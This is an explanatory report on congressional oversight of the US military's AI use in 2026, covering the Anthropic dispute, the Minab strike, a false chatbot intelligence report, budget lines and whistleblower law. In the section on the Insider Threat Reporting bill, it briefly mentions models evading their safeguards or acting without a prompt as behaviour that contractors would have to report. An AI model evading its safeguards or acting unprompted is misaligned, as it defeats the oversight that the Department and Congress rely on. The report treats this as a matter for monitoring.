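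Neither outlet established what Claude had done. The Journal called Claude's exact role unclear, according to SAN's *Pentagon used Anthropic AI in Maduro raid as contract faces review*, and Anthropic told Fox News it could not comment on "any specific operation, classified or otherwise".

After the raid, an Anthropic employee asked someone at Palantir how the military had used Claude. A senior administration official told Axios that Anthropic's question had "caused real concerns" and that the Department would reevaluate the partnership. Anthropic probably asked because it couldn't see how the military was using Claude, so a senator who questioned the company might not have learned much.

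In September, *AI Technology Played a Key Role in U.S. Capture of Nicolás Maduro* (Martinez, 2026) reported that a federal court ruling had confirmed Claude's involvement, though not its function. Such a ruling would be official confirmation, almost nine months after the raid. But Martinez relied on a White House correspondent's post on X, so the Journal and Axios reports remain the better evidence.

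It is unclear whether anyone told the committees about Claude. They could have received a detailed account of the raid without learning which software the planners used, because none of the notification duties requires the executive to name it.

### The dispute over permitted uses

The Department and Anthropic were also arguing over what the military could do with Claude. According to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), Anthropic wanted contract terms that ruled out certain uses connected with mass surveillance of US citizens or fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Department insisted on being free to use the software for "all lawful purposes". After the talks broke down, the Department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk to national security, and Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

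Senators reacted to press coverage. On February 26, Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, said he was "deeply disturbed by reports" that the Defense Department was bullying a leading company (Office of Senator Warner, *Warner Raises Alarm Over Defense Dept Pressure on Anthropic*, 2026). On March 23, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), a Massachusetts Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about what looked to her like retaliation.

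Two days later Warner and five other Democrats wrote to companies instead of the Department. A press release reprinted by Capitol Releases lists the recipients as xAI, OpenAI, Alphabet, Meta, Amazon Web Services and Microsoft. In the letters, published by Senator Warner's office (2026), the senators asked which models each company had supplied to the Department, on which computer systems and at what classification levels. They also asked whether anyone had trained or tested the models for bulk surveillance of Americans or for lethal weapons that operate without human oversight.

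Two of the senators' questions were about how Congress might find out about misuse. Some companies have engineers with security clearances who work alongside military users, while the executives they report to may have no clearance. The senators asked whether these engineers had any way to warn their bosses. They also asked when a company would tell Congress about unlawful or unethical use, and whether its contract limited such disclosures. They asked for answers by April 3. It is unclear whether the companies replied.

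The senators described the dispute differently. Warner's group wrote that the Department had rejected Anthropic's request to put the restrictions in writing. Warren later wrote that the Department was trying to eliminate limits it had already accepted in a contract. Both could be true if the parties had agreed to some limits earlier and then failed to renew or extend them, but nobody can check this without the contract.

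In June Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced the Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act, a framework for how the Department adopts and uses AI. Coons is the senior Democrat for defense appropriations, and Reed is the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee. *Ranking Members Coons, Reed introduce bill to require human safeguards* (2026), from Coons's office, presents the bill as a response to the Department's treatment of companies that demanded safeguards.

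Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, partly answered the senators' question about which models the military had when he spoke to a small group of reporters at a trade conference in September. He said that the Department had moved about 90% of its work on classified systems from Anthropic to other suppliers. According to Michael, users of the Maven Smart System liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found xAI's Grok faster than either. He also called it a mistake that the Department had been "solely reliant on one model". Knowing about that reliance before the dispute could have led Congress to ask what would happen if the Department and its supplier fell out.

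### Eight companies on classified networks

On May 1, 2026, the Department announced agreements with Google, Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, OpenAI, Reflection and SpaceX, which xAI is now part of. The companies would put their technology on the Department's classified networks for "lawful operational use". Warner's group had written to five of these companies or their owners in March, but not to Nvidia, Reflection or Oracle.

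Warren (2026) wrote to Hegseth again on July 6. She complained that, despite earlier requests from Congress, the Department had given no details of the contracts beyond the kind of network and the "lawful operational use" standard. The Department had reported that in five months, more than 1.3 million employees wrote tens of millions of prompts and set up hundreds of thousands of agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own. These figures show that AI use was widespread, but not whether the results were accurate or what commanders did with them.

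Warren asked for the full terms of all eight agreements and for any differences between them. She wanted to know whether the Department had offered these companies narrower terms that it had refused Anthropic, and whether OpenAI's terms had changed since its first agreement in February. She asked why the Department had chosen Reflection, which had not publicly released a model, and whether any official had discussed the choice with Donald Trump Jr., the President's son. She also asked how the Department checks targeting information that AI produces and whether it uses AI on bulk data about Americans.

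Warren asked for answers by July 20, unclassified where possible. Because she is a member of the Armed Services Committee, her complaint is fairly strong evidence that the Department had not sent the contracts to the whole committee. Hegseth's staff could still have described the terms privately to the committee's leaders.

"Lawful use" is also hard to assess from outside. Warren pointed out that no law prohibits the Department from using lethal autonomous weapons in war, so a contract that permits every lawful use would permit them. The Department's own directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but the Department can change that directive, and Warren asked whether it planned to.

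### The school at Minab

On February 28, 2026, an American strike hit a girls' elementary school in Minab, Iran, reportedly killing at least 175 people, about 120 of them children. In March, 46 senators pressed Hegseth for a full investigation, according to Capitol Releases. Meanwhile, NBC News, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that the military was using AI to choose targets in Iran, and The Washington Post described the role of the Maven Smart System. Members of Congress called for oversight after reading these reports, according to a news article republished by Newswav.

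By July the press knew more about the Minab investigation than Congress had officially been told. In a letter of July 13 published by Senator Schiff's office (2026), 25 senators wrote that investigators had reportedly submitted their findings in April but that senior officials were still reviewing them. Journalists had reported that an analyst noticed as early as 2019 that the site seemed to have changed from a naval facility into a school. The analyst recorded this in a digital tool that was not connected to the main targeting database, and nobody updated the database after later reviews of the site. According to another report, the system warned that the information was old, but people ignored the warnings in order to save time.

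The 25 senators did not mention AI in their July letter, and the failures they listed could produce the same mistake with any software that drew on the database. In September, Reed, who had signed that letter, joined Warner and Coons in citing public reports that "an AI-targeting platform" had relied on outdated geographical data at Minab. The two accounts are compatible, since an AI system may have used the outdated database, but the later one puts much more emphasis on AI.

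In October two House Democrats went further, telling the President that the public had a right to know if the military had killed schoolchildren "based on the faulty advice of an AI chatbot". An outdated database entry and bad advice from a chatbot would require different remedies. The senators had asked for the complete investigation, which might show which failure occurred, and for an unclassified version.

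### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated across the US military warning that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. The military prepared to intercept the ship. CNN revealed the episode on September 18 in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026).

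An analyst at Special Operations Command Pacific asked an AI chatbot to analyze a Chinese ship's manifest, and the chatbot misidentified the cargo, according to Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026). The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), citing CNN, reports that officials found the mistake and called off the operation. One of CNN's four anonymous sources said the intelligence report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war". Central Command did not immediately comment. The claim about war is one person's judgment, but boarding a Chinese ship on false information would have been serious even if war was unlikely.

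Three days after the story appeared, Reed's office announced that he, Warner and Coons were seeking an investigation, according to Targeted News Service. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) quotes at length their letter to Hegseth and Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. The senators asked the officials to give inspectors general unrestricted access to examine the ship incident and the Minab strike. They also wanted the investigators to find out whether there had been other serious, undisclosed failures involving AI targeting, and to publish more of their findings.

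The senators blamed a policy of moving too fast. They criticized the administration for revoking National Security Memorandum 25, a Biden-era policy on AI in national security, and for treating governance as an obstacle to adopting AI. It is unclear whether Hegseth or Clayton replied.

The false report had nearly led to a confrontation with China, so the duty to tell the intelligence committees about significant failures may already have applied. Yet Warner, one of the Senate committee's two leaders, cited "a public report" as his source.

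The inspectors general for the Defense Department, the State Department and the US Agency for International Development have also begun coordinated oversight of the Iran war, according to USAID OIG's *Inspectors General Initiate Coordinated Oversight for Operation Epic Fury*. A statute requires such coordination for certain operations that last more than 60 days. This oversight gives them a reason to examine AI targeting in Iran but does not require them to.

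### The president's use of Grok

Press reports around the start of October described an Oval Office meeting in December 2025, shortly before the Maduro raid. President Trump reportedly "spent hours" talking to Grok while meeting Elon Musk, whose company makes it, and asked how Venezuelans would respond to Maduro's capture.

On October 29 Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, the senior Democrats on the House Judiciary and Oversight committees, asked the White House for a closed briefing by November 11. According to *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* (Wilkinson, 2026), they wanted to know about contracts with AI suppliers, security, who could see the data and whether chatbots had caused earlier incidents. They also argued that the Presidential Records Act, which makes a president's official records public property, covers what Trump and his staff type into a chatbot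 and what it returns. It is unclear whether the White House gave the briefing.

Congress would find it very hard to discover a conversation like this by any formal route, because it needs no budget line or new program and a president can have one on a visitor's phone. If the White House keeps the records, as Raskin and Garcia say it must, Congress might later learn what happened. The reports do not show that Grok influenced the decision to capture Maduro, and a president can ask a chatbot for an opinion without acting on it.

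### What closed briefings may have added

The public record of these events consists mostly of announcements, news stories and letters.

| What became public | When it happened | First public source | Later response in Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's use in the Maduro raid | January 3, 2026 | Wall Street Journal, February 13 | Letters to six other AI companies, March 25 |
| Agreements with eight companies | May 1, 2026 | The Department, the same day | Warren's letter, July 6 |
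| Outdated target data at Minab | February 28, 2026 | Press reports, by July | Letter from 25 senators, July 13 |
| False report about a Chinese ship | Spring 2026 | CNN, September 18 | Request for inspectors general, September 21 |
| The president's questions to Grok | December 2025 | Press reports, around October 1 | Request for a briefing, October 29 |

The letters show what members were willing to say in public, which may be less than they knew. Warner is one of the Gang of Eight, and Reed is one of the eight committee leaders who may hear about waived special access programs. Either could have learned about the ship in a closed briefing months before CNN's story and then waited until he could discuss it without revealing secrets. Ron Wyden did something similar in 2013, when he asked James Clapper about NSA surveillance that Wyden already knew about.

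Senators' public statements give mixed hints about how much they knew. In February Warner said that the company under pressure had "already provided enormous utility to the intelligence community and warfighter", which suggests he knew something about how the agencies used its models. In September he, Reed and Coons asked whether there had been other, undisclosed AI targeting failures. The question suggests they doubted that their briefings had been complete, though they may have already known of such a failure and wanted an inspector general to confirm it.

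All the letters also came from Democrats, who were in the minority. *Sen Warner blasts Trump admin for excluding Democrats from briefings* (Mion, 2025) reports that in October 2025 the administration briefed only Republicans on military strikes against boats in the Caribbean. Those briefings were not about AI, but they show that the senior Democrat on the intelligence committee could miss a briefing that Republicans received. NewsNation's *Democrats see Hegseth curtailing Congress's oversight role* quotes Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, as saying that getting answers to basic questions had been "difficult, and at times impossible". Republican committee chairs may therefore have known more about the military's use of frontier models than any of the letter writers.

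Even they may not have known about errors, because briefings would cover what the Department planned to do under the agreements and what it had struck in the war. In November, Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn (2026), in *Questions for Congress*, were still proposing questions for Congress to ask about AI targeting and the protection of civilians.

### The Super Intelligence Office

In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official correspondence, websites, reports and job titles. The Department renamed its Chief Digital and AI Office, which runs the Maven Smart System, as the Super Intelligence Office. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for hypothetical systems far more capable than people, but the new name does not mean the Department has one. Vincent (2026) notes in *Questions about DOD’s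 frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the order also left existing AI laws unchanged.

The office redesigned its website at the same time and removed most of the information about its staff. By late November its leadership page listed only Cameron Stanley, who runs the office, and his deputy, Andy Mapes. Spokespersons would not say who was in charge of the Maven Smart System. The Department had appointed Colonel Molly Solsbury to that job only in August, but an anonymous source told Vincent that she no longer held it and that several other senior jobs were vacant.

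The new name is at worst a nuisance for Congress, whose staff will need to search future reports for both terms. The Department announced the change, and Stanley said that existing programs would continue, whereas officials and contractors quietly turned part of TIA into Basketball. The missing names matter more, because a legislator who wants to question the person responsible for a program must first find out who that is. The defense committees can presumably still ask the Department, but other members, reporters and outside researchers can no longer look it up.

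### A bill that would inform the Department

In October, Senators Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, proposed the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act. It would give the Department 180 days to write reporting rules for companies with AI contracts worth $100 million or more. The four 2025 contracts would probably qualify if the law counts their ceilings rather than what the Department has spent so far.

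The companies would have to describe their security measures and say who can access a model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model behaves. They would also have to report suspected break-ins and sabotage, and any "concerning" behavior by a model, such as evading its safeguards or acting without a prompt. They would have to tell the Department about a theft of weights within 72 hours of discovering it, and about concerning behavior within seven days of judging it serious. At least every 90 days, each company would certify that its information was still accurate and complete.

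All the reports Vincent describes would go to the Department, not to Congress. Banks told her that the bill would "give the Pentagon the visibility it needs". Committees might still benefit, because they could ask the Department for documents that nobody currently has to write.

The reports would also cover what happens inside the companies and their models more than how the military uses the models. A company that noticed its model inventing facts might have to tell the Department. But if an analyst believed an invented fact and put it in an intelligence report, as reportedly happened with the Chinese ship, the Department would already have the information. Nothing in the bill, as Vincent describes it, would require the Department to tell Congress.

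## What can budgets, contracts and required reports reveal?

Even when the Department of Defense refuses to discuss how it uses AI, it must ask Congress for the money. Its request for fiscal 2027, dated April 2026, includes about $50 billion for AI, and most of the budget papers are public. The AI money is hard to find in them because more than half of it is in a line called "Major Equipment". Budget papers are good evidence that a program exists and of roughly what it costs, but they contain much less about how well it works.

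### From account to project

Officials divide research money into accounts, such as "Research, Development, Test and Evaluation, Army". Each account contains budget activities, which range from basic research through prototypes to systems already in use. Each activity contains program elements, which in turn contain projects.

The Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026) lists each program element with three years of figures. The element numbers are coded. In 0603040A, for example, "06" stands for research and development, "03" for advanced technology development and "A" for the Army. A final "E" means DARPA. The R-1 gives only a title and dollar amounts for each element. To find out what the money is for, readers must look up the number in separate justification books, where an "R-2" exhibit describes the element and further pages describe its projects. Equipment purchases have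 a separate summary list, the P-1, and their own description pages.

A reader can usually learn from these papers which office wants the money, how mature the technology is and how the request compares with earlier years. It is harder to tell why a line has disappeared. The Army's "Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Advanced Technologies" line (element 0603040A) and two similar Army lines had $68.2 million between them in fiscal 2026, but the Army requested nothing for any of them for 2027. It may have stopped the work or moved it, and the R-1 has no column to show where money went. A move is plausible, since appropriators had approved all 13 of the line consolidations the Army requested for 2026, according to Federal News Network's *Congress pushes back on parts of DoD's acquisition reform agenda* (2026).

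DARPA also reorganized its budget lines. In fiscal 2025 it had $353 million under "Information & Communications Technology". That line has had no money since, and DARPA's applied research now appears under titles such as "Access and Awareness" and "Making, Maintaining, Supply Chain and Logistics". A congressional aide who followed DARPA's computing research would have to read the new descriptions to find it.

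Searching a budget by title can be badly misleading. The main research line named after the Department's AI office fell from $330.3 million in fiscal 2025 to a requested $11.2 million in 2027, while "Alpha-1 Development Activities" grew from $48.5 million to a requested $1.47 billion. HigherGov's *Alpha-1 Development Activities*, a page from a company that sells government contracting data, describes Alpha-1 as an effort to speed up the Department's adoption of AI and autonomy.

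### Classified lines and intelligence totals

The R-1 includes classified research in its totals but doesn't describe it. For fiscal 2027, $58.7 billion of the $218.8 billion regular research request, or 27%, is labeled only "Classified Programs". The share was 22% in the budget Congress enacted for 2026. About half of the classified money for 2027 is in a single Air Force row worth $29.1 billion. The Space Force's classified row grew from $6.6 billion to $17.3 billion in a year.

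The service named on a budget row may not control the money. The Air Force's budget has long included funds that pass through to other agencies, mostly for intelligence, and the public list does not separate them. Another $9 billion belongs to a "Classified Organization". The Department also wants $227.2 million for "WALKOFF" and $29.8 million for "Regarding Trench", titles that don't explain what the money is for.

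The intelligence agencies publish less. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* on intelligence budgets, there are two budgets, the National Intelligence Program for policymakers' strategic needs and the Military Intelligence Program for tactical needs. The law requires the President to disclose the total requested for the national program, and the Director of National Intelligence need not disclose anything else. The Director's office gives that total as $81.9 billion for fiscal 2027 in *DNI Releases FY 2027 Budget Request Figure for the National Intelligence Program* (2026). The Department of War gives the military program's total as $50 billion in its *Fiscal Year 2027 Military Intelligence Program Budget Request* and rules out releasing any further details.

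Outsiders can learn little from these numbers. ODNI's *DNI Releases Appropriated Budget Figure For 2025 National Intelligence Program* (2025) reports that Congress appropriated $73.3 billion to the national program for fiscal 2025, so the 2027 request is $8.6 billion higher. Nobody without a clearance can tell whether any of the increase is for AI, including the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's part of Maven. Adding the intelligence totals to the Pentagon's classified lines would also count some money twice, because much of the intelligence budget is inside the defense budget.

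The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2026*, an explanation of that year's defense spending law, puts all its changes to classified programs in a classified annex. It also defines a "program, project, and activity" as the most specific item in the law, the annexes, the committee reports or the budget lists. Congress can therefore control a secret program line by line, if someone with access reads and understands each line.

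### How much does the Department want for AI?

Most of the AI money in the 2027 request is outside the regular budget. The Department asked for $350 billion of its $1.45 trillion as "mandatory" funds, which would come from a reconciliation bill rather than the annual spending bills. A reconciliation bill can pass the Senate without the 60 votes that most bills need. In September, the Congressional Research Service (2026) listed AI among the priorities for which the Department had requested mandatory funds.

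The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) requests $46 billion for "Sovereign AI Infrastructure". This would pay mainly for government-owned computing centers, including a "strategic training core", and for some centers that contractors own and run. Another $2.4 billion is for "AI-Enabled Deterrence" and $500 million is for a set of showcase AI projects. The other $53.6 billion in this section of the request is for drones.

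News reports give different totals, mostly because they count different things, as with the three cost figures for TIA in 2003. DefenseScoop reported a request of close to $30 billion for AI supercomputers and the data centers to house them. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, gave $58.5 billion for AI and joint command and control together. Defence Blog, a military news site, found a separate $4.2 billion procurement line with no earlier funding.

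| Requested for fiscal 2027 | What it counts |
|---|---|
| $11.2 million | The AI office's own research line |
| $1.47 billion | Alpha-1, including $500 million in mandatory funds |
| $4.2 billion | A procurement line titled "Sovereign Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure" |
| $29.5 billion | The "AI Arsenal" of data centers and supercomputers |
| $46.0 billion | All "Sovereign AI Infrastructure" |
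| $48.9 billion | The three mandatory items with AI in their names |
| $58.5 billion | AI and joint command and control |
| $102.5 billion | The three AI items and drones |

The best figure for the Department's open AI request is probably about $50 billion, which is $48.9 billion plus the $970 million in regular funds for Alpha-1. This total leaves out the Maven Smart System, AI built into weapons, and AI paid for from classified lines. The infrastructure depends almost entirely on whether Congress passes the reconciliation money.

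The AI Arsenal is the largest piece that a reader can trace to a particular line, but it is easy to miss. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Budget Estimates* (2026) for procurement include it in "Major Equipment". The main table on that line's description page shows only $213 million for 2027 because it omits mandatory funds. A second table lists the AI Arsenal separately, but with an amount of 0.000. The $29.5 billion appears in the summary at the front of the book, where officials explain that it would pay for hardened data centers cleared for secret work and their first AI supercomputers.

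If the $29.5 billion and the separate $4.2 billion line are both part of the $46 billion, $12.3 billion remains. It may be in the accounts for operations or construction. It isn't in the research list, where nearly all the mandatory money goes to other programs.

Jules Hurst, the Department's acting comptroller, said officials had deliberately put critical priorities in the reconciliation package to gain flexibility in how and when they spend the money, MeriTalk reported. Congress had already found such money hard to oversee. A 2025 reconciliation law provided $23 billion for Golden Dome, a missile defense project. Appropriators complained that the Department had not supplied complete budget details, so they could not assess how much money was available to specific program elements or oversee the project properly. They ordered a spending plan within 60 days. Starting with fiscal 2028, they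 also want a separate budget volume that traces Golden Dome money across the whole Department. A similar volume for AI would put the AI Arsenal, Alpha-1 and Maven in one place.

### Searching for "AI-Enabled Deterrence"

Public documents give only a limited picture of the $2.4 billion for AI-Enabled Deterrence. Officials describe it in one sentence, as money to "accelerate disruptive capabilities", and say the details are classified. They don't name a budget line.

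The next step is to look for the same amount in the R-1's column for mandatory funds. Exactly $2.4 billion appears there beside element 0604791D8Z, "Multi-Domain Joint Operations". The element had $3.3 million in fiscal 2026, so the new request is more than 700 times larger. HigherGov's *Multi-Domain Joint Operations (MDJO)* describes a program that the Office of the Secretary of Defense runs to find and develop priority capabilities for joint military operations. The Department had requested $20.3 million for it in 2026, and Congress provided $2.3 million of regular funds.

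The same method works for the neighboring items. The $53.6 billion for drones almost exactly matches the mandatory request for the "Defense Autonomous Warfare Group", and the $500 million for AI projects matches the mandatory part of Alpha-1. Multi-Domain Joint Operations is the only line in the research account for defense-wide agencies with $2.4 billion in mandatory funds, so the Department very probably put AI-Enabled Deterrence there, although the matching amounts do not prove it.

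The search yields a probable name, a number, an office and a dollar amount. It does not identify the "disruptive capabilities" or who would build them, and contract records could not help until the Department had money to award. But a cleared aide could use the element number, 0604791D8Z, to ask for the element's classified description instead of asking vaguely about secret AI.

### Moving money after the vote

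After Congress approves a budget, the Department can still change its plans by reprogramming, which means moving money from one purpose to another. Under the fiscal 2026 spending agreement, the four defense committees must approve in advance any change that moves more than $15 million or 20% of a procurement or research line, whichever is less. The limits are cumulative, so officials cannot avoid them by splitting a large transfer into small ones.

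The limit is therefore only $460,000 for a line of $2.3 million, and $15 million for any line above $75 million. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* on reprogramming adds that some changes need approval whatever their size, including starting a new program, canceling an existing one or affecting an item Congress has marked as a special interest.

These requests can reveal what an annual budget did not. In 2018, they showed that the Department wanted to build Maven's algorithms into Air Force systems. But the limits apply to money moving into or out of a budget line, so officials have more freedom to move money between projects within a line. Merging lines extends that freedom to more projects. Federal News Network reports that the Army got its 13 mergers for 2026, but appropriators refused its request to raise the limits to $50 million for procurement and $25 million for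 research.

Public records of intelligence transfers are less detailed. In a form dated July 17, 2026, the Department of War (2026) moved $23.8 million under a section of the National Security Act that covers transfers of intelligence funds. Officials stated that the transfer was "necessary for national security interests" and that it changed the purpose for which Congress had provided the money. They also certified that Congress had not denied any of the items.

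### Operating funds, prime contractors and other transactions

An AI program can drop out of view without anyone lying if its budget line is merged or renamed, or if it is paid for from operating funds. Appropriators track research and procurement by line, but they treat the whole operation and maintenance account as a single program. The Department sends them a more detailed breakdown, but it still groups activities broadly. The Department often buys commercial software subscriptions with operating money, and a subscription to a frontier model could easily be included in a headquarters' general running costs.

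A company may also work on a program through a prime contractor, the firm that signs the government contract and hires others to do some of the work. Google worked on Maven under ECS Federal, so a search of the Department's direct contractors would not have found Google.

"Other transaction" agreements are flexible deals exempt from most federal purchasing rules. Congress authorized them partly to attract technology companies that don't usually work for the military. The Department used one in June 2025 with OpenAI, worth up to $200 million, and committed just under $2 million at the start. In many other cases, it signs with the manager of a consortium, who passes work to member companies. The record of the original agreement may name only the manager.

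### Will "super intelligence" break the search?

The Department issued its 2027 budget papers five months before the September 2026 order to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", so searching those papers for the old term still works as well as before. The fiscal 2028 papers, normally due in early 2027, will be the first full set since the order. Program titles may well change in them, because the order covers official reports.

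A reader should search for both terms and, where possible, for the program element number, which can stay the same when a title changes, though Maven's did not. The Department's own new name has already caused a small inconsistency in titles. One budget volume lists the line that holds the AI Arsenal as "Major Equipment, OSD" (Office of the Secretary of Defense) in its summary and as "Major Equipment, OSW" (Office of the Secretary of War) on the line's description page.

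The AI office has also moved its website from AI.mil to SI.mil, Vincent reports, which may inconvenience people who use old links. The order will probably have only a modest effect on budget searches, because the largest AI lines are already hard to find by name. Neither "Alpha-1" nor "Major Equipment" contains the words that the order replaces.

### Contracts, subcontracts and information requests

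Budget papers describe what officials want to buy, and contract records show whom they paid. The government publishes awards on USAspending.gov, where anyone can search by company, agency or description. Defense awards normally appear there after a 90-day delay. The database also includes many subcontracts, because prime contractors must report those above a certain size. They generally need to report only the companies they hire directly, so a subcontractor's own subcontractors may be missing. Classified contracts are exempt from the reporting requirement.

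These records are most useful to someone who already has a name or an unusual phrase to search for. Shane Harris confirmed that "Basketball" was the old TIA prototype from a list of agreements that repeated the original contract's description word for word. Starting from a general term such as "data analysis" would have been much harder. A company's absence from the records proves little. Palantir, for example, did not receive any of the five Maven awards that the inspector general examined.

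Contract records also show the maximum the government may pay, which can be far more than it has paid so far. The OpenAI agreement's ceiling was about 100 times the first payment commitment. A one-line contract description rarely reveals whether a model is used to draft memos or choose targets.

Researchers can request the documents under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives anyone a right to federal agency records. Agencies may withhold classified information and companies' confidential business information, which together cover much of what a reader would want to know about a military AI contract. Requests can also be slow. John Greenewald waited two and a half years for the Trailblazer audit, and The New York Times had to sue for the report on warrantless surveillance.

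The Freedom of Information Act does not allow agencies to withhold information from Congress, but the Justice Department applies that rule only to committees and to chairs acting for them, so a member who asks alone has the same rights as any other requester. A minority-party member's letter to an agency may therefore be no more effective than a journalist's request.

### Reports that Congress orders

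Congress can also require the Department to report on a subject, as it did with TIA in 2003. The defense authorization act for fiscal 2025 requires annual reports to the defense committees, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The Department's own directive requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use in the field, but the deputy secretary may waive the review in urgent cases. The fiscal 2026 act requires the Department to notify the committees of waivers.

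An earlier act, for fiscal 2024, requires the Department to notify the committees within 30 days of any change to the directive. This partly addresses Elizabeth Warren's concern that the Department could drop its requirement for human judgment over the use of force, although the committees might learn of such a change only after it has taken effect.

These duties cover a narrow group of systems. The Maven Smart System recommends targets and weapons, but a person orders the strike, so it would probably not count as an autonomous weapon. Even if the committees received every required report on time, those reports might not cover Maven's errors.

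The fiscal 2026 act also ordered the Department to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee by April 1, 2026, under the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The committee must study AI more advanced than today's, including artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. Its report to the defense committees is due on January 31, 2027. Of the current reporting duties, this one comes closest to requiring the military to say what it plans to do with future frontier models.

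It is unclear whether the Department set up the steering committee by the deadline or has delivered the autonomous weapons reports on time. Such reports go to committees, and outsiders usually can't tell whether a report is late or a committee has received it but not discussed it. The Department does sometimes fail to supply required documents. In the fiscal 2026 spending agreement, appropriators found that it had asked for permission to sign multi-year contracts for 13 munitions without supplying the documents the law required to justify them.

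Pentagon officials now use AI to write some of their reports to Congress. *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026), published in June, quotes the advice "Use GenAI.mil, do the best you can" in its headline. By then, 1.5 million Pentagon personnel were using GenAI.mil. It is unclear how many reports officials have drafted this way or how carefully anyone checks them.

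A chatbot could help overworked staff finish a report on time, and a good editor could catch its mistakes. But a committee has few ways to check a report on a secret program against other evidence, so an invented figure might go unnoticed for years. An omission could be even harder to spot. Wyden and Dorgan started looking into the futures market after DARPA described the research in an appendix on minor programs, and a hurried official might let a chatbot cut that kind of material.

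## Can insiders and journalists bring a secret program to light?

People who work on a secret AI system may know how often it fails, something legislators can seldom learn from budget papers or required reports. US law lets intelligence employees tell Congress about serious problems without breaking secrecy rules. They must first go through an inspector general and usually the head of their agency, and complaints stalled there in 2019 and 2025. Employees of AI companies have weaker protection, and anyone who gives classified information to a reporter risks prison.

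### What counts as an urgent concern

The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 created a procedure for reporting an "urgent concern" to the intelligence committees. The term covers a serious or flagrant problem, abuse or violation of law in the funding, administration or operation of an intelligence activity. It also covers lying to Congress about such an activity or deliberately withholding an important fact from it, and punishing someone for reporting an urgent concern. A disagreement over policy doesn't qualify. Former employees and contractors may also use the procedure for problems that relate to their time on the job, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 5, §416*, a summary and copy of the statute.

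An analyst who believed that software was routinely flagging innocent people for surveillance could probably report an urgent concern. An analyst whose only complaint was that Congress had never heard of a lawful program would have a harder case, because they would have to argue that officials had deliberately withheld it. The agency could reply that it had not considered the program significant enough to report.

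A pending bill would make the analyst's argument easier. It would require the Director of National Intelligence to tell the intelligence committees about any novel use of AI before an intelligence agency deployed it, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). An employee who knew of an unreported system could then point to a specific duty that officials had ignored.

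### From the inspector general to the committees

The employee first reports the complaint to an inspector general, and ODNI's *Summary of Procedures for Reporting Urgent Concerns Pursuant to the ICWPA* gives a telephone number for doing so. The inspector general has 14 calendar days to decide whether the complaint appears credible. If it does, the inspector general sends it to the agency head or the Director of National Intelligence, who has seven calendar days to forward it to the intelligence committees with any comments. A complaint that appears credible should therefore reach Congress within three weeks.

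If the inspector general doesn't find the complaint credible, the employee may still take it to the committees, but must first notify the Director, through the inspector general, and get instructions on how to contact the committees securely. The law sets no deadline for giving those instructions, so a director can hold up a complaint by not answering. The Senate intelligence bill would require inspectors general to provide those instructions within seven days. The inspector general must tell the employee about each step taken on the complaint within three days, but nobody can challenge those steps in court.

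The procedure also leads only to the intelligence committees. An engineer worried about a secret military AI system unrelated to intelligence would normally go to the Department of Defense's inspector general. Members of the armed forces have a separate legal right to communicate with Congress, though it doesn't let them give classified files to people without clearance. In October 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered staff to clear their dealings with Congress through the Department's legislative affairs office. The order cannot cancel a statutory right, but it might still deter a cautious officer from contacting Congress.

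### Reprisals and security clearances

The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 did not protect whistleblowers from reprisal. A presidential directive in 2012 and a statute in 2014 barred agencies from firing or demoting intelligence employees, or revoking their clearances, for making lawful disclosures. Congress extended these protections to contractors in 2018.

The clearance matters most because an intelligence officer can't do the job without it. Losing it also cuts the officer off from files that might prove the complaint. An agency can suspend a clearance while it investigates some other security problem, and the employee must then show that the real reason was retaliation. The employee can appeal within the agency and then ask a panel of three inspectors general to review the case, but the panel can only recommend a remedy. Courts have mostly stayed out of clearance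 decisions since a 1988 Supreme Court ruling.

Recent events have probably made employees more cautious. During President Trump's second term, the administration has fired or forced out hundreds of intelligence officers. At least two of those fired had worked on an assessment that contradicted White House policy on Venezuela. In 2025, the office of Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, also revoked the clearances of current and former officials. These details come from a November 2026 Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *US spy agencies to be investigated over Donald Trump handling, Democrats say*. Representative Jim Himes, who will chair the House intelligence committee from January 2027, told Reuters that analysts now hesitate to write on controversial topics. Himes is a Democratic critic of the administration, but he cited an official workforce survey as well as his own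 impressions. He plans to investigate what he calls retaliatory firings.

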